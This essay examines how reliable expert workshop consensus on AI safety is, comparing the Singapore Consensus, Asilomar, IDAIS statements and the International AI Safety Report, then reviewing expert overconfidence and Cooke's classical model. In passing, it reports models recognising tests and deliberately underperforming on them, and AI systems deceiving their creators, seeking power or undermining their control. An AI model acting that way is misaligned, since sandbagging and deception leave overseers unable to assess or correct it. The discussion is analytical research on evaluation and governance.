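# How reliable is expert workshop consensus on AI safety approaches

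## What is a workshop consensus, and what would make it reliable?

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines AI safety as the field of research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. It argues that researchers in practice draw the boundary more narrowly and treat some work on AI's harms as marginal. An AI safety approach is a method or line of research that people hope will make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. A research agenda is a set of linked questions that researchers pursue because they expect the answers to reduce risk.

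Interpretability is one such approach. A modern AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training, and engineers can't simply read off from them why the model gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers study the model's internal workings to find out. Other researchers give models tasks to test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack, ideally before the developer releases the model. A third approach is scalable oversight, in which people use AI systems to help them supervise other AI systems whose work has become too advanced for a person to check unaided.

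None of these has a settled record. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that interpretability techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. They add that many standard tests fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

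Outside checks also seem to be scarce. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with keeping capable systems' aims and behaviour compatible with human values. None cited an independent verification of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten the true share that cite such verification could be as high as 28 per cent, but the practice is unlikely to be common.

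Governments and funders have to make decisions about AI safety before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Decision-makers therefore turn to experts, who tend to meet because the field is small. In March 2026, for example, the safety research organisation FAR.AI brought together more than 200 people for a programme that ranged from interpretability to governance, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. Such meetings have an advantage over the published literature because company staff know unpublished things about their own models. The meetings often produce a workshop consensus, meaning a view that someone reports the participants share, usually without a recorded vote.

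### Three things called consensus

Some bodies define consensus by counting votes. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) gives an example of a consensus rule in which a majority of members must vote and at least two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, must approve. Some AI safety projects also quantify expert opinion. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts rated areas from a list of 105 on a scale of 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability (how far $10 million would get). The workshop behind *AI Security Priorities* (2026) collected importance scores from 14 experts.

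O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to rate only the areas they knew, so any one score may come from far fewer than 53 people. The 14 workshop participants could also skip items. Even so, an outsider can ask for the figures, and another group can score the same list.

To negotiate a text, some participants write a draft, others object, and the drafters revise it until people can accept the remaining objections. The definition that international standards bodies use, in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), requires general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest, but not unanimity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors, is a negotiated text.

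The best account of how the process should run is Resnick (2014), *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, which describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force reaches consensus on technical standards for the internet. Resnick wants the chair of a group to ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then make sure that every technical objection gets a real answer. On this view, a hundred people in favour and five against might not be even a rough consensus if nobody has addressed the five people's objections.

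A text that comes through such a process has answered the objections raised against it, but that does not show how many people agree with it. The process can also fail through what Resnick calls "horse-trading", where two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal and both proposals go in. Horse-trading could easily produce a long list of research priorities on which everyone agrees.

The loosest kind of consensus is an impression that nobody objected. Treaty negotiators rely on something close to it. According to InforMEA, an information portal on environmental treaties, the presiding officer declares consensus from a "subjective assessment of the sense of the meeting", so long as no party formally objects. Delegates at least know which proposal they are accepting, while workshop participants often have no specific proposal before them. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) names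 "a common theme" of the talks at another FAR.AI event in July, that AI safety needs reliable measurements and enforceable standards. This is an organiser's interpretation of a day of talks, and the nearly 200 people present may not share it. Outsiders will often struggle to find out. For example, the event page *London Alignment Workshop* puts everything at that meeting off the record by default.

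Silence is hard to interpret. *The Rule of Non-Opposition*, a study of groups that decide by non-opposition, distinguishes approving a proposal from consenting to it, which only requires letting it pass. People may consent because they are persuaded, indifferent, or too tired to argue. Resnick calls the last of these capitulation and does not count it as consensus.

Researchers sometimes misjudge what others in their field believe. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, for their own views and their guesses about everyone else's. The respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that simply scaling up existing methods would solve the field's practical problems.

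Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, put similar questions to about 125 alignment researchers. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but believed that their colleagues did. They were better at guessing which research directions the community favoured. This is some reason to trust researchers' impressions about agendas, although Berg and colleagues recruited nearly everyone through a single online forum, and researchers can know what their colleagues favour without knowing what will work.

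### Reliability and validity

A panel's conclusion is reliable if a second, similar panel would reach it when given the same question. It is valid if it is true or, where the panel recommends an approach, if the approach works.

Suppose two panels of a dozen experts, working independently, are asked whether a new model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Both see the same test results, in which the model did badly, and both answer no. But the model had recognised the test and held back, so both panels are wrong. Ten more panels would be wrong too, because they would rely on the same flawed test. This scenario is plausible because Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that researchers have seen models underperform on tests in experiments.

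Navaie's proposed rubric for scoring safety research is a milder, real case. Raters who tried it on eight alignment papers agreed with a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rubric therefore gives fairly consistent scores, but Navaie leaves the question of whether higher-scoring papers make truer claims to future validation.

Reliability still matters because if two panels give opposite answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, and someone who has read only one report cannot tell whether it is the wrong one. A second panel can test reliability quickly, without waiting to see how events turn out, but only if it has a definite question to answer. A scored list provides one, and so does a negotiated text if the second panel starts from the same brief, but an organiser's sense of a common theme does not.

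### Four kinds of claim

Validity is harder to test, and how hard depends on what the panel agreed about.

Some claims concern the present, such as the claim that no leading company has publicly documented using scalable oversight in production, which a single published counterexample would immediately refute. Facts inside companies take longer to come out because developers disclose only part of what they know, but somebody already knows them.

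A forecast can be checked only once its date arrives, and only if it is worded so that it could turn out wrong. One statement in the survey by Michael and colleagues was that funding and jobs in NLP research would fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, which anyone with the figures can check in 2032. Another called it "plausible" that AI decisions could this century cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. A century without such a catastrophe would not show that this statement was wrong.

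Forecasts with probabilities attached can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. Someone who puts 80 per cent on each of ten forecasts is well calibrated if about eight come true, and overconfident if only five do. A workshop that reports "broad agreement" has stated no probability, so nobody can check its calibration.

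Value judgements are at the other extreme. One example is how much risk of disaster is acceptable in return for the benefits of releasing a model. Better facts or arguments may change someone's answer, but no future event will refute it. Bengio and colleagues note that no established mechanism exists for validating the decisions that developers make about acceptable risk before release. On such questions, a second panel with different members may disagree with the first without either having made a mistake, so the choice of members matters a good deal.

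The remaining kind of claim, and the one workshop participants in this field seem most drawn to, is that a certain research agenda is promising or should come first. Such a claim usually depends on the others. "Interpretability should come first", for example, depends on what the tools can do today, how soon AI systems will become hard to control, which harms matter most, and whether more work would produce results. O'Brien and colleagues at least separated importance from tractability, so a reader can see which the experts agree about. Evidence that a judgement about an agenda was wrong may take many years to appear, if it ever does.

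### Why research agendas seldom get a verdict

Part of the reason applies to science in general. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means choosing to work on it. Scientists can sensibly pursue ideas that are less believable than their rivals. Laudan judged what to pursue by its rate of progress, but Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, finds this hardly helpful for choosing in advance, because Laudan did not say how to measure the rate or how to weigh one problem against another. Eventual success cannot define promise either. *What Should We Do in Science?* points out that a new programme cannot have had much success before anyone has developed it.

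Fischer suggests weighing the knowledge a project might yield, discounted by the chance of getting it, against the project's cost. A single failure is weak evidence about whether a project was a good bet. Suppose an agenda costs 1 unit and enthusiasts give it a 20 per cent chance of producing something worth 10. By their estimate the expected return is 2, which makes it a good bet even though it will probably fail. Sceptics put the chance at 2 per cent, which makes it a bad bet with an expected return of 0.2. If the agenda fails, an observer who began evenly split between the two camps should still think it about 45 per cent likely that the enthusiasts were right, because enthusiasts had given failure an 80 per cent chance and sceptics 98 per cent.

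It is often unclear whether an agenda has failed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a hard core of central claims surrounded by auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction goes wrong, researchers adjust the auxiliaries and keep the core, which can be rational. When a planet strays from its expected orbit, for example, a Newtonian looks for another body pulling on it. An interpretability researcher whose tool misses a deceptive model can likewise blame the tool, and may be right. Lakatos considered it a sign of health when a programme predicts surprising facts and some of them turn out to be true. But a programme that has stopped doing this can recover, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, so we can usually say only that its prospects look poor for now.

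Another difficulty is that safety research largely makes claims about what will not happen, including in conditions nobody has tested. Navaie points out that researchers cannot ethically test to failure when the failure might be a catastrophe. An approach that has worked so far may have worked only because the systems were still weak.

The evidence on AI alignment in early 2026 was compatible with both optimism and caution, and experts disagreed about it. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left a safety job in the belief that current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had seen much the same evidence but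 thought that the field was still working "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman.

Consensus can also prevent people from gathering the evidence that would test it. If a workshop's view steers funding towards one agenda, rival agendas produce little because they lack money, and in hindsight they look as unpromising as the workshop thought. A panel can partly avoid this by naming a result it would expect within a year or two if the agenda were working, such as an interpretability tool finding a flaw that another team has deliberately hidden in a model. That part of the panel's judgement is then a forecast that can be checked by a set date.

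## How have AI safety gatherings arrived at their agreed statements?

To repeat a panel's exercise, an outsider needs to know how it was run, including who picked the members, who wrote the draft and what happened when people disagreed. The organisers of the best-known AI safety meetings have published some of this, usually in a paragraph or two.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met in Singapore to identify priorities for technical AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), published twelve days later, presents the result and describes how it was reached. A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, prepared a consultation draft. It drew on the *International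 AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues, and at least 13 other documents on research priorities, including three from the leading AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Every participant received the draft and could comment on it in writing and in person. After several rounds of changes, the writers had a text "designed to synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". They describe no vote, no private ratings and no rule for how much support a topic needed, and they don't say whether anyone objected to the final version. The five writing coordinators presumably decided which comments to accept. One of them, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, also sat on the planning committee.

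Adding a topic to a draft like this is easier than removing one. A participant can propose a new sentence, and few people will mind. A participant who thinks an agenda is a waste of money has to say so to the colleagues who work on it and argue against text that published priority lists already support. So the document is better evidence of what participants would tolerate than of what they would have ranked first. The document opens with the names of everyone who contributed to the process, and contributing is a weaker commitment than signing the text.

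The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew more than 100 people from 13 countries, and a new edition followed in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updates the 2025 text, so participants were again commenting on a draft, and its core had already been published as a consensus a year earlier. All eight members of the 2025 planning committee sat on the new 14-member steering committee. Two of the three lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had coordinated the writing in 2025. The many similarities between the two editions are little evidence of reliability, because the second panel was largely a continuation of the first.

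In 2026 the organisers again describe rounds of feedback but no vote. They write that they are encouraged by "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities". For each of seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse and child safety, they also list the directions that "experts judge most urgent". They give no figures for either claim. They also report "a broad expectation in the scientific community" that hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, will spread and disrupt cybersecurity within months. This forecast is specific enough to check during 2027, but the organisers cite no survey showing how many scientists share it.

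The largest change between the editions concerns societal resilience, meaning research on how society can prepare for and recover from AI failures and misuse. In 2025 it was the last sub-section of the chapter on control, which deals with monitoring AI systems after release. In 2026 it became a fourth main area beside risk assessment, development and control, and research on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem moved with it. The organisers say a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Other topics lost prominence, such as metrology, the science of making measurements precise and repeatable, which had its own heading in 2025 but not in 2026, although some of the material may sit elsewhere.

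The organisers' explanation for promoting resilience is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether it is complete. Perhaps people who attended both meetings changed their minds after a year of incidents. Perhaps the 2026 meeting included more people who already worked on resilience, or the lead writers favoured it and no one objected. If participants had scored the same list of topics in both years, readers could compare the scores of those who attended twice to see which explanation fits.

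The 2026 meeting also produced a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision. It sets out ten principles, including "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs. The organisers drew on input from the companies that develop agents, and acknowledge that the evidence for some principles is much more mature than for others.

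### Asilomar's 90 per cent rule

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, took a more measurable approach at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. It wanted to find out what vision of AI the community shared, if any. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the process. Staff compiled a long list of published views on how society should manage AI and reduced it to a set of principles. Before the conference, they asked attendees to suggest improvements and additions in a survey, and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, proposed new ones and sometimes produced several competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants.

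The often-quoted 90 per cent figure is right and gives readers more information than Singapore does, but the institute's account omits the level of support for each principle, the number of people who answered and the versions that failed. Also, 90 per cent support for each principle does not mean that 90 per cent of participants supported the whole list. If each principle had exactly 90 per cent support, the average participant would have withheld support from 2.3 of the 23, and it is possible that nobody at the meeting supported all of them.

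A high threshold also favours wording that people can read in different ways, especially when the organisers test several versions and keep those that pass. One of the principles advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is no consensus about them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who signed, took this to mean that safety researchers should assume AI will become maximally capable. Dan Weld, another signatory, agreed because, as a scientist, he dislikes unjustified assumptions. But he objected to the suggestion that superhuman AI was close, and called that concern a distraction from problems such as job loss. Both count towards the 90 per cent, though they would probably have given a funder opposite advice.

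The philosopher Patrick Lin signed too, and approvingly described the list as a kind of meta-analysis of earlier proposals. In *Patrick Lin Interview*, Conn (2017) went through some of the principles with Lin, who had reservations about most of them. The first says AI research should aim at "beneficial" intelligence, but Lin thought "beneficial" meant different things to different people. Lin asked who could object to the principle on safety.

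Others have criticised the guest list. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, note that the conference was by invitation only and argue that it served to promote longtermism, a movement that gives great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future. They trace the format to the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, where 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, developed guidelines for their own research. Participants at a follow-up event twenty-five years later concluded that this model no longer suited the subject, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Blue and Hogan do not show that a more varied group would have rejected the 2017 principles, but agreement among 90 per cent of the people one organisation invited does not establish the same level of agreement across the field. Outsiders also could not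 follow the whole debate. Conn (2017) notes in *Beneficial AI 2017* that the meeting ran under a "FrieNDA", an informal promise of confidentiality, so the institute posted talks only with approval.

### Signed statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of senior scientists and governance experts, mainly from China and Western countries. Bengio, Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. Meetings followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, and each produced a statement with a list of signatories.

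According to the organisers' summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a day of discussion in Beijing "culminated in" a statement on red lines. The signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The next day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. Either the group settled the wording within about a day or someone had prepared much of it beforehand. The organisers do not say who drafted the statement, whether the group voted or which proposals it dropped.

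Signatures are more informative than a list of contributors because they show exactly who accepted which text. But a signature applies to the whole text. The Shanghai statement combines a claim that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control with recommendations for safety evaluations, international red lines and systems that are safe by design. Someone who accepted the claim but doubted one of the recommendations could only sign or not sign.

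A missing signature is also hard to interpret. The organisers list Ya-Qin Zhang among the scientists who met in Venice, but not among the signatories of the Venice statement. Zhang signed the other three statements, so the missing signature may not reflect disagreement.

Later statements build on earlier ones. The Venice signatories proposed that developers should have to demonstrate to national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Scientists who attended Venice but not Beijing therefore started from red lines that were already settled. This makes negotiation efficient, but it also means the Venice statement should not be counted as fresh support for the Beijing one.

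### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for writing it, including what happens when experts disagree. The chair, Bengio, appoints the writers and has the final decision on scope and wording. An advisory panel nominated by governments comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final version may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

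Only the panel has this option under the rules, which give no equivalent right to the writers or the many outside reviewers. The UK government wrote these rules for the first report. Its web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still describes them, though officials updated the page in July 2025 while the second edition was in preparation.

The writers have also been open about disagreement in general. In the foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the chair says the experts agree on some points and disagree on others, especially about AI systems that do not exist yet. In the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, the 96 experts state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

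A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations all reviewed a consolidated version. The writers incorporated feedback "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it, so it does not establish that 100 experts agree with any particular sentence. The report is closer to a literature review with many advisers and one responsible editor, and readers should judge its claims by the studies it cites.

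The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes stricter rules for a similar body, a United Nations panel on AI. An advisory council would review the panel's annual report, and its members could change the wording only if two-thirds approved the amendment. They could also add footnotes of dissent. The rules are meant to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

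These documents share people as well as subject matter. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, helped to lead both Singapore meetings and signed all four IDAIS statements. Of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee, eight had signed at least one IDAIS statement. Casper and Mindermann, the Singapore writers, also worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Casper as a writer and Mindermann as an adviser. The Singapore drafts also started from the International AI Safety Report. A recommendation that appears in all three sources therefore comes from one overlapping group of experts, not three separate ones.

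### Smaller technical workshops

Organisers of smaller meetings tend to disclose who attended but little about how the group reached agreement. The clearest example is *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of a 2025 meeting in San Diego. There, members of an international network of government bodies that test AI systems met researchers and companies. The summary lists eight "areas of consensus", including that evaluators should set clear objectives and describe their methods so that others can repeat the work.

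The summary also lists five open questions, including what evaluators should prioritise when money and staff are short. Attendees "did not reach consensus" on how much flexibility templates for evaluation reports should allow. The list is useful because few organisers publish open questions alongside the agreed points. Participants agreed on general good practice but left open the choices that involve trade-offs. The institute does not say how many people attended or how anyone judged that they agreed. It attributes the areas of consensus to the network's members and the open questions to discussions with industry, so it isn't clear whether the companies shared the consensus.

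*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) contains the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, held in San Francisco in November 2024. Staff of Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, organised the meeting and brought in an outside facilitator. The organisers name 28 participants, with affiliations that include Meta, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI, a group that builds open models. None of the 28 is listed under OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the companies that sell the leading closed models. A facilitator can stop one person from dominating a discussion, but this one may still have missed objections that people from those companies would have raised.

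The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a day-long workshop at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) names one organiser, four discussion leads and several dozen participants, at least four of them from the NSF. Most of the others were academics, many of whom may apply to the NSF for grants. With NSF staff present, they had a reason to agree that the subject deserved more research, whatever they thought of particular approaches.

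Better disclosure is possible at this scale, since the 14-person workshop on AI security described earlier collected importance scores, and the 53-expert survey of research priorities collected them without a meeting.

The table below compares the main processes, using the organisers' own accounts of them.

| Process | Who chose the participants | Who drafted | Views recorded before discussion | Threshold | Dissent published |
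|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 | Future of Life Institute, by invitation | Institute staff, then small groups | Survey for suggestions; no scores given | 90% support for each principle | Not with the principles; some signatories expressed doubts in interviews |
| IDAIS, 2023–2025 | Not stated | Not stated | None mentioned | Individual signature | None mentioned |
| Singapore, 2025 and 2026 | Not stated | Planning committee in 2025; writers updated that text in 2026 | Comments on a draft; no ratings mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
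| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments nominated the panel; the chair appointed the writers | Writing team under the chair | None mentioned | None; the chair decides | Panel members may add notes |
| San Diego, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated; the UK institute published the summary | None mentioned | None mentioned | One point without consensus, no names |

### What the organisers want from these texts

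The organisers of the Singapore meetings could fairly reply that they were not trying to measure opinion. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which helped to organise the 2025 meeting, describes the core objective as a practical, shared research agenda. The officials want to give governments, including those of Southeast Asia, a common language for cooperating on research, and they call the document a beginning rather than an endpoint.

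Tegmark and colleagues compare AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share information on aviation safety. They think rival companies and countries could cooperate in the same way on matters such as risk evaluations and standards, where they would lose little by sharing. A negotiated text is a sensible tool for this purpose, because participants only have to find areas where they are willing to work together, even if nobody thinks those areas are the best use of additional funding. A formal vote might even do harm if officials from an outvoted country felt they had to distance themselves from the result. Such a document should be judged by whether it leads to joint projects.

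The organisers also use the texts as evidence of what experts think. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the web page of the 2025 conference, states that the aim was to "demonstrate substantial consensus" around important research areas. In 2026 the organisers hoped that the consensus would inform research funding. But a funder with a limited budget needs to know which topics experts would put first and how strongly they disagree, and a list that everyone can accept does not show this.

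The Singapore organisers could have collected participants' individual views without giving up the negotiated text. Asilomar's organisers polled their participants and still produced a document that people would sign. In Singapore, they could have asked the 100 or so participants to score a list of topics privately before sending them the draft, then published the anonymous scores in an appendix.

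## How accurate are individual experts, and how overconfident?

Even if the hundred or so people in Singapore had scored research topics privately, the scores would have been only as good as their individual judgment. Experts clearly know more about their subjects than outsiders do, but that does not mean they can judge how much they know. Psychologists test this by asking questions with numerical answers, such as the length of the Nile. For each question, the person gives a low and a high figure that they are 90 per cent sure lie on either side of the truth. Over many questions, a well calibrated person's ranges contain the truth about nine times in ten.

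When most people estimate an unknown quantity by giving a range, the range contains the true answer about half the time. In an early study, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges wide enough to miss only 2% of the true answers. Between a third and a half of the answers fell outside the ranges, depending on the group. Students who saw their results and tried again still missed about one in five.

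Knowing a subject does not necessarily make people less overconfident about it. In 2008 Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Ilan Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego questions about the IT industry and the university, so that each group was expert on only one subject. Participants gave ranges that they were 90 per cent sure contained the right answer. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which made them more likely to contain it, but were also narrower, which made them less likely to. These effects cancelled out, and experts were about as overconfident as novices. Both groups had expected the experts to be much better calibrated.

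Overconfidence depends partly on how the question is asked. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people's ranges contain the truth more often when they give the low and high figures in separate steps, probably because each step makes them think of different reasons. People are also less overconfident when they choose between two answers and say how sure they are than when they give a range. But ranges are the relevant test for anyone who has to say when a dangerous capability will arrive or how much a safety technique will help.

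### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

In 2008, Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three things that psychologists had been calling "overconfidence". Suppose someone gets five questions right on a ten-question quiz. Thinking they got seven right is overestimation. Wrongly thinking they did better than most people is overplacement. Being 95 per cent sure that they got between six and eight right is overprecision, because the range is too narrow for what they know.

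People can overestimate their own performance without overplacing themselves, that is, without overrating how they compare with others. In Moore and Healy's experiments, people who took hard quizzes overestimated their own scores but tended to think that others had done better. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others. Moore and Healy explain this by proposing that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses move towards what they expected beforehand, especially for other people. For example, someone who expected to score five but scored two might guess three for themselves and four for everyone else.

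Overprecision was more persistent. It is also the kind of overconfidence that matters most for a workshop, because a researcher can be modest about their standing among colleagues and still be far too sure that an approach will work.

### Pundits and weather forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known record of expert forecasting in 2005. Starting in the 1980s, he collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay much the same. The experts did about as well as someone who gave all three outcomes an equal chance, and they were less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Events they called impossible or nearly so happened about 15 per cent of the time, and about a quarter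 of the events they called certain did not happen.

Specialists were hardly better at forecasting events in their own region than experts from other fields were. The worst forecasters tended to explain everything with one big idea, and they did particularly badly on long-range questions in their own speciality. When they were wrong, many said they had been nearly right, or right about everything except the timing, and an advocate of a research agenda can defend a failed prediction in the same way.

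Some other professionals are very well calibrated. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American weather forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rained on about 30 per cent of those days. Gideon Keren found something similar among expert bridge players who estimated their chances of making a contract. Doctors in one study were much worse. When they gave a patient nearly a 90 per cent chance of having pneumonia, the patient had it only about a fifth of the time.

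Feedback explains much of the difference. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, hundreds of times a year. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had long studied the skilled intuition of firefighters, agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with prompt feedback.

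AI safety researchers get quick feedback on some things, such as whether code works or a model passes a test, but very little on whether a research agenda reduces the risk of catastrophe. Their judgements about this barely meet the conditions Kahneman and Klein describe, so we should expect them to resemble those of Tetlock's experts more than those of weather forecasters.

### Cooke's classical model

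One answer to overconfidence is to test the experts before relying on them. Roger Cooke set out a method for this in 1991, called the classical model. Analysts have used it for volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and the contribution of ice sheets to sea-level rise. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the formulas.

The analyst begins with seed questions, which should come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analyst knows but the experts do not. A volcanologist, for example, might estimate colleagues' unpublished measurements of an eruption. For each question, the expert gives three figures, which the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, 5 per cent of the true answers should fall in the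 lowest range, 45 per cent in each of the middle two and 5 per cent in the highest.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% figure | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Between the 5% and 50% figures | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Between the 50% and 95% figures | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Above the 95% figure | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Calibration score | | 0.014 | 0.68 |

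Expert A's 90 per cent ranges missed five answers out of ten, and Expert B's missed one. To turn the counts into a score, the analyst first multiplies each count by the natural logarithm of the count divided by the expected count. An empty range contributes zero. For Expert A the four results are 2.77, −1.62, −1.22 and 5.38, which add up to 5.31. The analyst then doubles the sum, which gives 10.62 for Expert A and, by the same steps, 1.50 for Expert B. This number is larger when the counts are further from the expected pattern.

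The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a number at least that large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only a rough approximation with as few as ten questions. Expert A's score is 0.014, so chance is a poor explanation for the result. Expert B's score is 0.68, so those answers are compatible with good calibration.

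Calibration alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges, so the analyst also computes an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that covers every expert's figures and the true answer, and extends it by a tenth at each end. An expert scores highly by concentrating probability in a small part of that interval. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. Expert A, whose figures are 40, 50 and 60, puts 90 per cent of the probability in a fifth of the interval and scores 1.15. Expert B, whose figures are 25, 50 and 75, scores 0.37. An expert's final information score is the average over all the seed questions.

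An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. If those widths are typical of the two experts, A gets 0.014 × 1.15, or about 0.016, and B gets 0.68 × 0.37, or about 0.25. B therefore has 94 per cent of the weight when the analyst averages their probabilities on the questions that matter, even though A's information score is about three times B's. The analyst can also give no weight to experts below a minimum calibration score, choosing the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the seed questions.

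Calibration scores depend heavily on the number of seed questions. If Experts A and B had each answered twenty questions with the same proportions, A's score would have fallen below 0.0001 and B's to 0.39. Scores from panels that answered different numbers of questions are therefore not comparable.

Calleo points out that the calculation also assumes the seed questions are unrelated, although analysts often ask for the same quantity in several regions or years. In one panel on political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions concerned the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If an unforeseen worldwide surge pushes up all eight answers, one mistake by an expert counts as eight. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5 per cent. Calleo estimates that the panel's 21 questions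 carried as much information as about 11 unrelated ones.

The panel still scored poorly after correcting for this. All 15 experts whom Calleo scored had calibration scores below 0.001 by the usual method, and after the main correction only one came close to 0.05, a conventional threshold. The three who gave the narrowest ranges were also the worst calibrated. Calleo reanalysed two more panels, one on terrorism and conflict and one on oil and economic growth. Of the 29 experts in all three panels, one scored above 0.05 by the usual method and three did after the correction. Calleo chose the panels for the structure of their questions, so they may not be typical, but the results give some reason not to take a specialist's stated certainty at face value.

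### Do the weights help?

The obvious alternative is to weight every expert equally, which needs no seed questions and offends nobody. Early comparisons favoured Cooke's weights, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Louis Goossens judged the methods on the same seed questions that had determined the weights. They also scored the methods by the product of calibration and information, the measure that Cooke's method rewards. Doing well on such a test does not show that the weights will help on new questions.

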